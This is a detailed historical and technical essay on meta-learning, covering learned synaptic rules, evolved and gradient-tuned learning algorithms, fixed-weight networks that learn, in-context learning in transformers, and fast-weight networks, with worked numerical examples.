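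The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain ranged from 32 to 84 per cent, depending on which of three standard algorithms the search started from. Much of this gain came from weak starting code. On nine tasks the team also started from stronger open-source programs, and the median gain fell to 2.6 per cent. On one simulated running task, the program evolved from the weaker code scored about 9,050, while the open-source program scored about 11,000 before any evolution.

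When Chalmers evolved rules on a single task, they were almost useless on others. Li and colleagues also evolved a separate program for each task, but theirs transferred better, probably because each search began with an algorithm that already worked on many tasks. They tested four winning programs on eight other tasks each. Three improved on the starting code in six or seven tasks, while the fourth, which changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, improved on it in only two.

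## Could a learning rule be tuned like a network's weights?

A genetic algorithm receives only a score for each candidate rule, which doesn't show which of the rule's numbers to raise or lower. This is one reason Chalmers's runs had to train so many networks. In the same year, the brothers Yoshua Bengio, at McGill University, and Samy Bengio, at the Université de Montréal, proposed a more direct method. If the numbers in a learning rule can vary smoothly, calculus gives the direction in which to change each of them, so gradient descent can tune the rule much as it tunes a network's weights.

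Yoshua Bengio and his brother Samy wanted to optimise the learning rule together with the networks that used it. Yoshua announced a technical report on the idea on 21 November 1990, and Neuron Digest (1990), an email newsletter for neural network researchers, circulated the abstract that December. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991) followed with a conference paper, *Learning a synaptic learning rule*.

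The Montreal group's interest was partly biological. A synapse is the junction between two nerve cells, the counterpart of a connection in an artificial network. Nobody knew exactly how synapses change when an animal learns. The group hoped that searching for effective learning rules among those a real synapse could follow would suggest some answers.

### One rule for every connection

The parametric learning rule in the Montreal work has four inputs, all available at the synapse:

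$$\Delta w = f(x, y, w, m;\ \theta)$$

Here *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* the activity of the receiving neuron, *w* the current weight, and *m* a modulating signal from a third neuron that acts on the synapse. The symbol θ stands for the rule's adjustable numbers, or parameters. (In the formula from Hospedales and colleagues, θ meant the weights and ω played this part.)

The modulating signal replaces the target output in Chalmers's formula, which could train only a single layer. If the network's wiring gives a modulating neuron information about the error at the output, a local rule can use that information to train hidden units, but the designer has to provide the wiring.

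The simplest choice for *f* is a weighted sum of products. Four quantities give 16 possible products if each quantity appears at most once: a constant, the four quantities alone, six pairs, four triples, and the product of all four. Each product has its own parameter as its weight. A designer who has reason to think only some products matter can drop the rest.

The brothers required all the synapses in a large group to use the same function, across networks learning different tasks, to prevent the rule from becoming too specialised. If every connection had its own rule, each rule could contain the right weight for its connection. The outer loop would then have solved the tasks, and the networks would have nothing to learn. Sharing also keeps the search small, because a network with 100 connections and a separate seven-parameter rule for each would have 700 numbers to tune, whereas a shared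 rule has seven.

The brothers allowed for a few different rules in one network because inhibitory synapses, for example, may change differently from excitatory ones. They also proposed starting the search from existing biological knowledge. The first version of the rule could combine several modules, each imitating a known synaptic mechanism, and the outer loop would then adjust the combination.

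### The gradient of a learning rule

In ordinary training, a weight affects the output directly, whereas a parameter of the learning rule affects the final error only through the weight changes the rule makes during training. Calculating the parameter's effect therefore requires following the whole course of training.

Take a network with one weight and a rule with one parameter. At each step,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta w(w_t;\ \theta)$$

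A small change in θ affects the new weight in two ways. It alters the change made at this step, and it has already altered the old weight through the earlier steps. Let $s_t$ be the sensitivity of the weight to the parameter, $dw_t/d\theta$. The chain rule gives

$$s_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{\partial \Delta w}{\partial w}\right)s_t + \frac{\partial \Delta w}{\partial \theta}, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The sensitivity starts at zero because the initial weight does not depend on the rule. After *T* steps, the gradient of the final error *E* is

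$$\frac{dE}{d\theta} = \frac{dE}{dw_T}\, s_T$$

The outer loop adds up these gradients over all the tasks and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. Then it trains the networks again from the start with the new rule.

With many weights, each pair of weight and parameter has its own sensitivity. The bracket becomes a matrix, because changing one weight alters the activity of other neurons, which alters the updates to their weights. It usually takes less computation to store the course of training and work through it backwards, from the final error to the first step. One backward pass then gives the gradient for all the parameters.

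A learning rule's parameters, θ, can be tuned like a network's weights, using the same calculation as backpropagation in a recurrent network. The weights that the rule updates take the place of the recurrent network's activations, since they carry information from step to step, and θ takes the place of its weights, since it stays the same at every step.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and its output is the weight times the input. The input and target are both 1, and the rule is

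$$\Delta w = \theta(1 - w)$$

This is the delta rule with θ as its learning rate. After one step the weight is θ, and after two steps it is 2θ − θ². The remaining difference from the target is (1 − θ)², so the error, taken as half the squared difference, is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^4$$

The recurrence for the sensitivity gives 1 after the first step and 2(1 − θ) after the second. The derivative of the error with respect to the final weight is −(1 − θ)². Multiplying the two gives

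$$\frac{dE}{d\theta} = -2(1-\theta)^3$$

which is also what one gets by differentiating the error directly. The gradient is zero at θ = 1, where the network learns the task perfectly in one step.

| θ | Weight after one step | Weight after two steps | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.031 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.002 | −0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
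| 3 | 3 | −3 | 8 | 16 |

An outer loop with a step size of 1 moves θ from 0.5 to 0.75 in its first step, and the error falls by a factor of 16. The next step moves θ only to 0.78 because the gradient is now close to zero. If θ starts at 3, the first step moves it to −13, and the error rises from 8 to 19,208.

Longer training makes this worse. After *T* steps the gradient is −*T*(1 − θ)^(2*T* − 1). For 20 steps, its magnitude is less than a ten-billionth at θ = 0.5 and more than ten trillion at θ = 3. These are the vanishing gradient problem again and the exploding gradient problem.

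Partly for such reasons, gradient descent was never the group's only method. The 1990 report also considered genetic algorithms, and Bengio, Bengio and colleagues added simulated annealing in *Generalization of a Parametric Learning Rule* (1993). Simulated annealing changes the parameters at random and always accepts improvements. It sometimes accepts worse results too, but less often as the search goes on, so that it can escape poor solutions early. Neither method needs a gradient, but both need many more trials than gradient descent.

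The rule in the table does not generalize well. In a second task, the input is 2 and the target is still 1. The delta rule now changes the weight by θ × 2 × (1 − 2*w*), and each step multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − 4θ. The best value is θ = 0.25. With θ = 1, which was perfect for the first task, the difference goes from 1 to −3 to 9.

Tuning on both tasks together gives θ ≈ 0.35. After two steps, 42 per cent of the original difference remains on the first task and 17 per cent on the second, so the rule is mediocre on both tasks but fails on neither. Adding more tasks of the same two kinds would not help, because no single learning rate suits both inputs. If the rule also divided the change by the square of the input, θ = 1 would solve both tasks in one step. So the outer loop can find only the best rule of the form the designer chose, and a richer form can contain a much better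 rule.

### A sea slug, logic and classification

The 1997 chapter by Bengio and colleagues covers experiments on Boolean functions, classification, and conditioning in a model of a sea slug's nervous system.

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* has about 10,000 neurons, many large enough for biologists to identify individually, according to *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning*. A light touch on the animal's siphon normally produces a weak withdrawal, and a shock to the tail produces a strong one. After the touch and shock are repeatedly paired, the touch alone produces a strong withdrawal. The shock activates neurons that strengthen the siphon sensory neuron's connection, and they do so more strongly if that sensory neuron has just been active.

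This fits the parametric rule closely. The touch provides the sending activity *x*, and the shock provides the modulating signal *m*. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that

$$\Delta w = 0.01(1 - w) - 0.05x + 0.1m + 0.3xm$$

and that the weight starts at 1. A touch alone lowers the weight by 0.05, so the animal gradually stops responding to harmless touches, which is called habituation. If nothing happens for a while, the first term brings the weight back towards 1, which is recovery. A shock alone raises the weight by 0.1, so the animal responds more strongly to everything that follows, which is sensitisation. The same term makes a shock restore a response that has faded, which is dishabituation. A touch and a shock together raise the weight by 0.35, which is conditioning. The brothers listed all five phenomena in 1990 as behaviour that their networks should reproduce, and a rule with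 five coefficients can produce them.

Tuning such a rule is an unusual use of the outer loop because the target is an animal's behaviour rather than a set of correct answers. The error is the difference between how the model responds and how the animal would. Since the designer copies the circuit from biology, the search only has to find the synaptic rule. A rule that reproduces the behaviour is a hypothesis about the synapse, and other rules may reproduce it just as well. In the example above, it would be hard to tell from the animal's behaviour whether the conditioning term was slightly larger.

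Boolean functions were a harder test of the rule as a learning method. The tests included linearly separable functions, like those Chalmers used, and functions that need hidden units, such as exclusive-or. The networks were still tiny, and exclusive-or has only four patterns to learn. Backpropagation could already train networks on far larger problems.

The classification tasks were closer to ordinary uses of neural networks. There were also several of them, so the group could tune a rule on some and test how well it worked on the others.

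### How many tasks does a rule need?

Chalmers had measured task generalisation by experiment. The Montreal group also developed a theory of it, which they first presented in French at a conference in Nîmes in 1992. They based the theory on the work of Vladimir Vapnik, a Soviet mathematician who had studied when a system that performs well on its training examples will also perform well on new ones.

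Vapnik's answer depends on capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns of answers a system can be made to fit. A system with a large capacity can fit a small set of examples by accident, so its success on them is weak evidence. In one common form, leaving out a small allowance for bad luck, the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln(2N/h) + 1\right)}{N}}$$

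where *h* is the capacity and *N* the number of examples. Bengio and colleagues moved this reasoning up one level. The learning rule takes the place of the system, its parameters determine the capacity, and each task counts as one example. Two conclusions follow. A rule tuned on more tasks should do better on new ones, and a rule with too many adjustable parts should do worse.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *N* to *h*. If the number of parameters is used as a rough estimate of capacity, a rule with seven parameters trained on 1,000 tasks would have a margin of about 0.22. A rule with 16 parameters would have a margin of about 0.31 on the same tasks and would need almost 2,300 tasks to match the smaller rule's margin.

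Nobody in the early 1990s tuned rules on anything like that many tasks. With seven parameters and 20 tasks, the margin is about 0.98, and the largest possible error in this kind of formula is 1. So the theory could not guarantee that any particular rule from these experiments would work on new tasks. It predicted the direction of the effect, but researchers needed experiments to measure its size.

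In the group's experiments, a rule with seven parameters did better on new tasks than one with 16. Tuning on more tasks also helped, as it had in Chalmers's runs. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier reported in *On the search for new learning rules for ANNs* (1995) that their practical results supported the theory.

The comparison between the two rules probably reflects overfitting, but the search may also have failed to find the larger rule's best setting, because it had more than twice as many parameters to adjust. If the smaller rule is the larger one with nine parameters set to zero, the larger rule's best setting must do at least as well on the tuning tasks. Overfitting should therefore make the larger rule better on those tasks and worse on new ones, while a failed search should make it worse on both.

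The group recommended using prior knowledge to design the form of the rule. The theory justifies this, since each term removed reduces the capacity. But a person who chooses the seven terms and removes nine unhelpful ones has done part of the search, so the designer deserves part of the credit for a small rule's success.

The Montreal theory assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) later developed a more general version. In it, the outer loop chooses a set of possible solutions for the inner loop to search, and a good set contains solutions to tasks the system has not seen. Baxter proved that a set chosen using enough tasks is likely to suit new tasks from the same environment. The theorem holds even if none of the available sets is perfect. Like the Montreal theory, though, it gives no reason to expect a rule tuned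 on small logic problems to work on large images.

### The rule that beat backpropagation

In all of this work, as in the example with two inputs, the group had to fix the rule's formula and number of parameters before tuning could begin. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) removed that restriction in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* by using genetic programming to search for the rule's form and parameter values at the same time.

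In this kind of search, each candidate formula is a tree. The delta rule, for example, has a multiplication at the top, with the learning rate and the input in one branch and the target minus the output in the other. Mutation and crossover replace whole branches, so the number of parameters can change during the search.

On classification tasks, this method found better rules than the group's earlier optimisation methods. Its best rule also outperformed backpropagation "for a given set of tasks". Until then, the best result in this area had been the rediscovery of a known rule.

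William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the rule resembled backpropagation except that "differential is cubed". The differential is most likely the slope of the unit's squashing function, which backpropagation multiplies by the error signal.

Cubing the slope concentrates learning on the units whose outputs have not yet settled near 0 or 1, and the others hardly change. With the usual squashing function, a unit whose output is 0.5 has a slope of 0.25, and one whose output is 0.9 has a slope of 0.09. For the same error, backpropagation gives the first unit a signal nearly three times as large as the second unit's. With cubed slopes, the signal is more than 21 times as large.

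That could well help on some tasks, since it protects what the settled units have learned. It could also do serious harm. If an output unit gives 0.01 when the target is 1, it is badly wrong, but its slope is only about 0.01. The cube of that slope is about a millionth, so the unit receives a signal 10,000 times smaller than under backpropagation and may never recover. Designers of later networks mostly did the opposite. For classification, they commonly use an error measure that cancels the slope at the output, so that a confidently wrong unit receives a large signal.

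The comparison also depends on how carefully backpropagation's learning rate is set. The cubed slope is never more than a sixteenth of the ordinary slope, so the two rules need very different rates, and a poor choice for either would determine the result. A rule selected for its performance on some tasks also has an advantage on those tasks over one that people designed for general use. This follows from the group's own theory, by which a search that can also change the form of the rule has a greater capacity than one that only sets seven numbers, so it needs more tasks to support the same confidence.

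In *Backprop Evolution* (2018), a team at Google cited the 1994 paper and ran a much larger search of the same kind, evolving new versions of the equations that backpropagation uses to pass signals through a network. Several trained networks faster than ordinary backpropagation when training was short, but performed about the same when training continued until the networks stopped improving. The 1994 rule, which did not come into general use, may also have had a real advantage only on certain tasks and under certain conditions.

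### When did the Montreal work end?

The most cited Montreal publication, *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule*, dates from 1997, but the research is older. According to the group's own reference lists, they presented a paper with the same title at a 1992 conference in Dallas, Optimality in Biological and Artificial Networks. The 1997 version is a chapter in Levine and Elsberry (1997), *Optimality in Biological and Artificial Networks?*, a book named after the conference.

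The chapter therefore publishes work that the group had presented five years earlier and may have revised since, including the theory of generalisation and the experiments. The order of the research differs from that of the best-known publications. The idea and the gradient date from 1990, the theory from 1992, and the cubed rule from 1994. The abstract of the short 1995 article describes a theory and experiments much like those of the earlier papers. The last clearly new result from Montreal thus came in 1994, three years before the date that usually marks the end of this work.

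### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

The method has since produced a learning rule that beats human-designed ones on problems researchers care about. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tuned the rule for agents that learn from rewards.

Reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for better rules, as Chalmers had expected. Researchers have invented many formulas for estimating how good each of an agent's actions was and updating the agent accordingly, and none is clearly the right one.

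Oh and colleagues replaced these formulas with a second neural network. The agent outputs its choice of action and several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. The second network takes in these outputs and the rewards over a stretch of play, and produces a target for each output. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Because the meaning of some predictions is left open, the outer loop can determine what the agent predicts as well as how it learns from those predictions.

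The parameters θ are now the weights of the second network. The outer loop adjusts them to increase the rewards that a population of agents collects in different games. It finds the direction of each adjustment by backpropagating through the agents' updates, as in the example with one weight. It goes back through only a limited number of recent updates, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out any effects of changing θ that appear much later.

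The group first tuned a rule on 57 Atari games, a standard set of tests, and it surpassed all existing rules on them. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on difficult benchmarks that had not been used to discover it, a more important result for task generalisation. The rule did better on unfamiliar tasks when the researchers used more environments, and more varied ones, to find it. Chalmers and the Bengios had seen the same pattern with tasks that took a network a few passes to learn.

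The theory of 1992 and 1993 would not have encouraged anyone to attempt this. Seven parameters had worked better than 16, a neural network has vastly more, and 57 games is a small number of tasks. But Vapnik's formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and a limit that is too high to be useful does not predict failure. Counting each game as a single example also understates the evidence it provides, because an agent goes through a huge number of different situations and updates in one game, and the same rule has to be useful in all of them. It also matters that every agent in every game shares one set of θ.

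The Montreal rule had a biological aim, so it acted at each synapse and used only the information available there. Oh and colleagues dropped that aim. Their DeepMind rule sets targets for the agent's outputs, and ordinary backpropagation still turns those targets into weight changes.

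## Can a network learn while its weights stay fixed?

Chalmers and the Bengios searched for better ways to change weights. In 1990, Neil Cotter of the University of Utah and Peter Conwell proved that a network can learn without changing its weights.

While an ordinary network trains, its weights change from step to step, just as its activations do. Put both into one long list and call it the state, *s*. Each new example *u* then turns the old state into a new one by a fixed formula:

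$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t)$$

*F* contains the network's arithmetic and its learning rule, and it stays fixed while the weights inside *s* change. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, Cotter and Conwell (1991) treated learning algorithms this way, as dynamical systems whose equations have fixed coefficients.

In 1989 several mathematicians proved that a layered network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. Such a network can therefore approximate *F*, and if its outputs feed back into its inputs, it carries out one training step after another. Its own weights stay fixed and encode *F*, while the weights of the original network are now activations passed around the loop.

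### A stored value that moves

An ordinary network might have one weight, an input that is always 1 and a target of 2, and learn by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. If the weight starts at 0, it moves halfway to the target at each step, so its first four values are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

Now replace the weight with a unit whose activation is *z*. One connection of strength 0.5 runs from the unit back to itself, and another of strength 0.5 brings in the target:

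$$z_{t+1} = 0.5\,z_t + 0.5 \times \text{target}$$

The activation also goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, while both connection weights stay at 0.5. If the target then changes to −1, the activation drops to 0.375, then to −0.3125, and keeps moving toward −1.

This case is easy because the input never varies. With a varying input *x*, the output is *z* times *x*, and the delta rule's change is 0.5 × (target − *zx*) × *x*. Both require multiplying activations, which ordinary units cannot do exactly because they add up their inputs. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) described the general conversion for a single connection. A small recurrent network replaces the learning rule, taking in the connection's input, output, error signal and old weight and producing the new weight, which a loop holds until the next step. A product unit, which multiplies its inputs, replaces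 the connection itself, though ordinary units can approximate the product unit.

Storing weights as activity need not make a network much larger. In *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks*, Cotter and Conwell (1993) converted a network based on Fourier series to take its variable weights as inputs, which just doubled the number of neurons. The doubling covers only the use of the stored weights, and the learning rule that updates them needs additional units.

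Cotter and Conwell proved that for most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use, there is a fixed-weight network that behaves in almost the same way. Their conversion builds this network from a learning algorithm that someone has already written, but it doesn't show how to find a network that contains a better algorithm.

The imitation is only approximate, so its errors can build up. If each imitated step is wrong by up to 0.001, the total error in the example above never exceeds 0.002, because each step also halves the old error. But when the input is 0, the delta rule would leave an ordinary weight unchanged. The imitation's old errors then no longer shrink, and after 1,000 steps they could add up to 1.

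Cotter and Conwell pointed out that someone studying an animal's nervous system might have to measure fixed properties spread across the whole network, because the animal may learn without any synapse changing. They also thought fixed-weight networks would suit computer chips and optical hardware.

### One controller for three systems

Lee Feldkamp and Gintaras Puskorius, at Ford's research laboratory in Dearborn, Michigan, trained recurrent networks for practical tasks such as detecting engine misfires. With a colleague, they also trained a single network to predict the next value of 13 different time series. When the input switched from one series to another, the network's predictions were poor for a short time and then recovered, although its weights stayed the same.

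In *Fixed-Weight Controller for Multiple Systems* (1997), Feldkamp and Puskorius trained one network to control three unrelated simulated systems. Without control, one system settled at a point that depended on where it started, another moved in cycles that never quite repeated, and the third was chaotic. The network had to bring each system's three variables to zero and keep them there. It had two recurrent hidden layers, of eight and six units, and no input identified the system it was controlling.

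They trained the network by backpropagation through the last 20 time steps, and each weight update had to reduce the error on all the systems at once. In the harder version, each system also had its own constant offsets, so it needed its own steady control signals to stay at zero. Once the control is perfect, all three systems read zero, so only the network's activity can determine which signals to send.

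Feldkamp and Puskorius restarted each system a million times from random states and measured how far it was from zero after the first 100 steps. The largest deviation was 0.0015 without offsets and 0.13 with them. When they added noise, the chaotic system briefly escaped about once in 12,500 steps.

Feldkamp and Puskorius expected the controller to work only on the systems it had trained on and modest variations of them. The network was recognising which of three familiar systems it was controlling, which is much less than learning to control a new one. They declined to call it adaptive. Five years later Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002), in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, called such behaviour adaptive and described it as meta-learning that follows naturally from earlier training.

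### Networks that evolved to learn

In 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer used a genetic algorithm to search for fixed-weight networks that learn. Each neuron had a time constant, which sets how slowly its state changes. In a common step-by-step version, a neuron with time constant τ closes 1/τ of the gap to its current input at each step. The unit in the example above behaves like a neuron with a time constant of 2. A neuron with a time constant of 70 would keep traces of its inputs much longer.

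Yamauchi and Beer evolved networks to produce short sequences of bits, with a signal on one input neuron indicating whether the output was correct. They compared the task to a rat choosing left or right at each junction of a maze. A genetic algorithm set the connection strengths and time constants, and the best networks learned to produce the rewarded sequence while their connections stayed fixed.

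Blynel (2003), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, put a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. The robot had time to explore the whole maze only on its first trial, and on later trials the other arm contained a deadly zone. In six of ten runs, evolution produced a network with a perfect score. Blynel found that a single hidden neuron in one of these networks stored the reward's location. Its state was −1.27 after a trial with the reward on the left and 2.11 after one with the reward on the right. When he set the state by hand, the robot always turned left if the value was below −0.3 and always turned right if it was above −0.1.

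Researchers disagreed about whether to call this learning. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, reserved "learning" for lasting changes to the weights, called changes in activity "memory", and wrote that Yamauchi and Beer's networks only gave the appearance of reinforcement learning. Beer came to disagree, arguing with Phattanasri and Chiel in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007) that learning is a fact about behaviour and that its mechanism is a separate question. The animal evidence supports them, because the time scales of neural activity and synaptic change overlap.

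Blynel and Floreano (2002), in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, evolved fixed-weight networks and networks with changing weights on the same tasks. In a task where the reward moved after three trials, fixed-weight networks reached a high, stable score within about 40 generations, while only one of ten runs with changing weights solved the task reliably. But the networks with changing weights adapted better when the researchers altered the environment after evolution.

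It was also hard to evolve networks that could handle slightly harder learning tasks. Phattanasri and colleagues tried to evolve networks that could learn which of two smells meant edible food, and relearn it when the meanings swapped. Populations tended to settle on strategies that ignored the smell or the reward. Networks that did learn often failed on sequences longer than those they had evolved on. The researchers needed a population of 500 and a five-stage training schedule to overcome these problems.

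### Backpropagation as the outer loop

In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) still designed the algorithm that the weights encode. Two years later, the group used training to find the algorithm instead. They reasoned that any recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very bad one. Its final error changes smoothly with its weights, so ordinary gradient descent can improve it.

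In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used an existing training method, but arranged the data differently, to produce a network that could then learn with its weights fixed. Each training sequence came from one function, such as a particular quadratic, and the next sequence used another. At each step the network received a new pair of inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, along with the correct answer to the previous pair, and had to produce the answer to the new pair. The correct answer came one step late so that the network couldn't copy it. Since the same weights had to serve every function, the network could reduce its error only by working out the current function from the examples and storing the result as activity. Backpropagation across many sequences was the outer loop, and the inner loop, which learned each function, ran inside the network.

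The researchers tried four kinds of recurrent network on the 14 linearly separable Boolean functions of two inputs. The three plain ones failed. An error was reported for only one of them, a mean squared error of 0.21 on new sequences, compared with 0.25 for a network that always answered 0.5. The fourth was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997. Its error was 0.038 after 1,000 passes through the training data, and it also learned every other set of functions the researchers tried.

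| Functions | Examples per sequence | LSTM's error on new sequences | Examples needed to learn a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 separable Boolean | 64 | 0.038 | 6 |
| All 16 Boolean | 256 | 0.0058 | 6 |
| Semi-linear | 64 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

A semi-linear function here is one that a single neuron with two inputs can compute. A quadratic has the form *ax*₁² + *bx*₂² + *cx*₁*x*₂ + *dx*₁ + *ex*₂ + *f*, with the six coefficients drawn at random and the result scaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. For the quadratics, the LSTM had 12 memory cells and six ordinary units in its first hidden layer and 40 units in its second, with a total of 5,373 weights. The Montreal group had tuned rules with seven or 16 parameters.

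A mean squared error of 0.00068 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.026, or 4 per cent of the range. That average includes the first few examples of each sequence, which are too few for any method to identify the function. After the 35 examples, the highest mean squared error on any example was still 0.02, which corresponds to a miss of about 0.14.

Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative method that learned as fast. However, six exact examples are normally enough to determine a quadratic's six coefficients by solving equations, if one already knows that the function is quadratic. The LSTM had to discover that fact in training, which took 25,000 passes through 128 functions, or between 320 million and 3.2 billion examples. (The training started with 100 examples per function and later used 1,000.)

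### Why protected memory mattered

In a plain recurrent network, each step recomputes the activations, so a stored value changes a little each time. A loop that multiplies a value by 0.9 at every step leaves only 2.5 per cent of it after 35 steps, while a loop that multiplies it by 1.1 makes it grow 28-fold. The same repeated multiplication makes gradients vanish or explode, so training gets little information about how to store anything.

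Each memory cell in an LSTM feeds its value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function, so the value stays the same until the network adds something to it. An input gate multiplies whatever is about to enter the cell by a number between 0 and 1, which lets the network learn when to admit new information. Younger and colleagues thought both features were necessary.

Hochreiter and colleagues also argued more generally that every example of a function is equally informative, so swapping an early example with a late one should not change what the network has learned at the end. The step from one hidden state to the next must therefore neither shrink nor stretch the stored information on average. The unit in the worked example does not meet this requirement, because the latest target makes up half of the unit's value and the one before it only a quarter.

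The comparison was somewhat unfair to the plain networks. One of them received error signals from only two steps back, though it had to store information for much longer. But the others failed too, at several learning rates and with up to 20 times as many passes through the data.

Younger and colleagues examined the internal activity of the trained LSTMs. The Boolean network had given each of the 16 functions its own four-bit code. Because it had been trained on all 16, it was recognising familiar functions, like the Ford controller, and the test is weak evidence of task generalisation. The semi-linear network stored three continuous values, one for each number that defines such a function. It was estimating values that had not appeared in exactly that combination during training, which is much closer to learning. The quadratic network also produced a signal roughly proportional to 1 divided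 by the step number. Younger and colleagues thought this gave early errors more influence and sped up learning. A person designing a learning rule might well have chosen the same declining learning rate.

### Learning from a prompt

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Its weights don't normally change while people use it, yet it can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "river: A, table: B, ocean: A, chair: B, lake:", a good model will continue with A. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed this on a wide range of tasks with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

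Training a model on text has much in common with the 2001 experiment. Each document has its own subject, style and patterns, and the model is given the correct earlier words before predicting the next one and is penalized for every wrong prediction. Predicting well therefore requires extracting a document's pattern from its earlier part. Most of these models are transformers, which don't rely on a loop to carry information forward. A mechanism called attention lets each new word directly use the activity that earlier words produced, so earlier examples remain available anywhere within the model's length limit.

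In-context learning is partly a matter of recognizing a known task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and the models' accuracy barely fell, so the examples had mainly shown which task to do. But in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, for example calling positive reviews negative, and found that large models followed the swapped labels much more than small ones did. The large models must have been taking information from the labels themselves.

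Researchers disagree about how transformers learn from a prompt while their weights stay fixed. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Suppose the prompt gives the answer 2 for input 1 and the answer 4 for input 2, and asks about input 3. If a model has a single weight that starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the model predicts 3. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without that weight. It multiplies the new input by each example's input and answer, adds the results, and scales the sum by 0.1, which gives 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3.

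The layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the first step already explains, which leaves 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the calculation, adds 1.5 and predicts 4.5. Each layer performs one step, so the weight implied by these predictions goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, as in the example at the start of this section. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on such problems and found that the trained models behaved much like this construction and in some cases had the same weights.

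Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found more varied results on similar problems in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Their trained transformers sometimes matched gradient descent and sometimes matched exact solution methods, depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data. A transformer may thus use gradient descent when it has too few layers for a better method.

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected that these results are weak evidence about real language models, which train on ordinary text rather than streams of regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers learn in-context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), they compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the same examples. The two affected the model's answers differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples.

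In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google looked for a connection between prompts and weight changes that doesn't depend on the training data. After attention, a transformer passes its activity through a layer of weights. They showed that a prompt affects that layer's output as if it had changed the weights. Suppose a weight of 3 receives an activity of 2 without the prompt's examples and 4 with them. The output rises from 6 to 12, as it would have if the activity had stayed at 2 and the weight had become 6.

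This reverses Cotter and Conwell's equivalence by redescribing changing activity as a changing weight. The implied weight change is different for each word the model processes, whereas a weight changed by gradient descent stays changed for every later input. The equivalence also holds for any effect a prompt has, including a harmful one, so it is not evidence that the model is reducing an error.

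## Can a network rewrite its own weights?

Cotter and Conwell kept a network's weights fixed, so it learned through changes in its activity. Schmidhuber instead let the weights change at every step. He began in 1991 with one network that set the weights of another, and by the end of 1992 he had merged the two into a network that could change all of its own weights.

### One network sets the weights of another

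In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a slow network and a fast network. The slow network learns by ordinary gradient descent, and its outputs are changes to the weights of the fast network, which produces the answers. These fast weights can change greatly from one step to the next, so they work as a short-term memory.

Klaus Bergner, a student, tested the idea on the task of remembering where a car was parked. The fast network had one input, standing for the question "where is my car?", and three outputs, one for each parking slot, so it had three weights. When the driver parked in slot 2, the slow network received a brief signal and had to raise the second weight to nearly 1 and lower the others to nearly 0. When the question came later, the second weight passed the input on to the second output. The slow network also received three random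 signals at every step and had to learn to ignore them. The system learned the task within 6,000 steps.

At every step, each fast weight passes through a steep S-shaped function that pushes it towards 0 or 1. With no other change, a weight of 0.9 moves to 0.98 and then to 0.99, so the memory doesn't fade while the driver is away. But such a weight can hold only two values for long, which is enough for a parking slot but not for a learned quantity such as the weight of 0.65 in the delta-rule example.

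Neither network had feedback connections, which had seemed necessary for this kind of memory. Weights also offer much more storage than units, since connecting 100 units to each of 100 others takes 10,000 weights. The journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, suggested that a single weight may be enough to store a piece of information over time.

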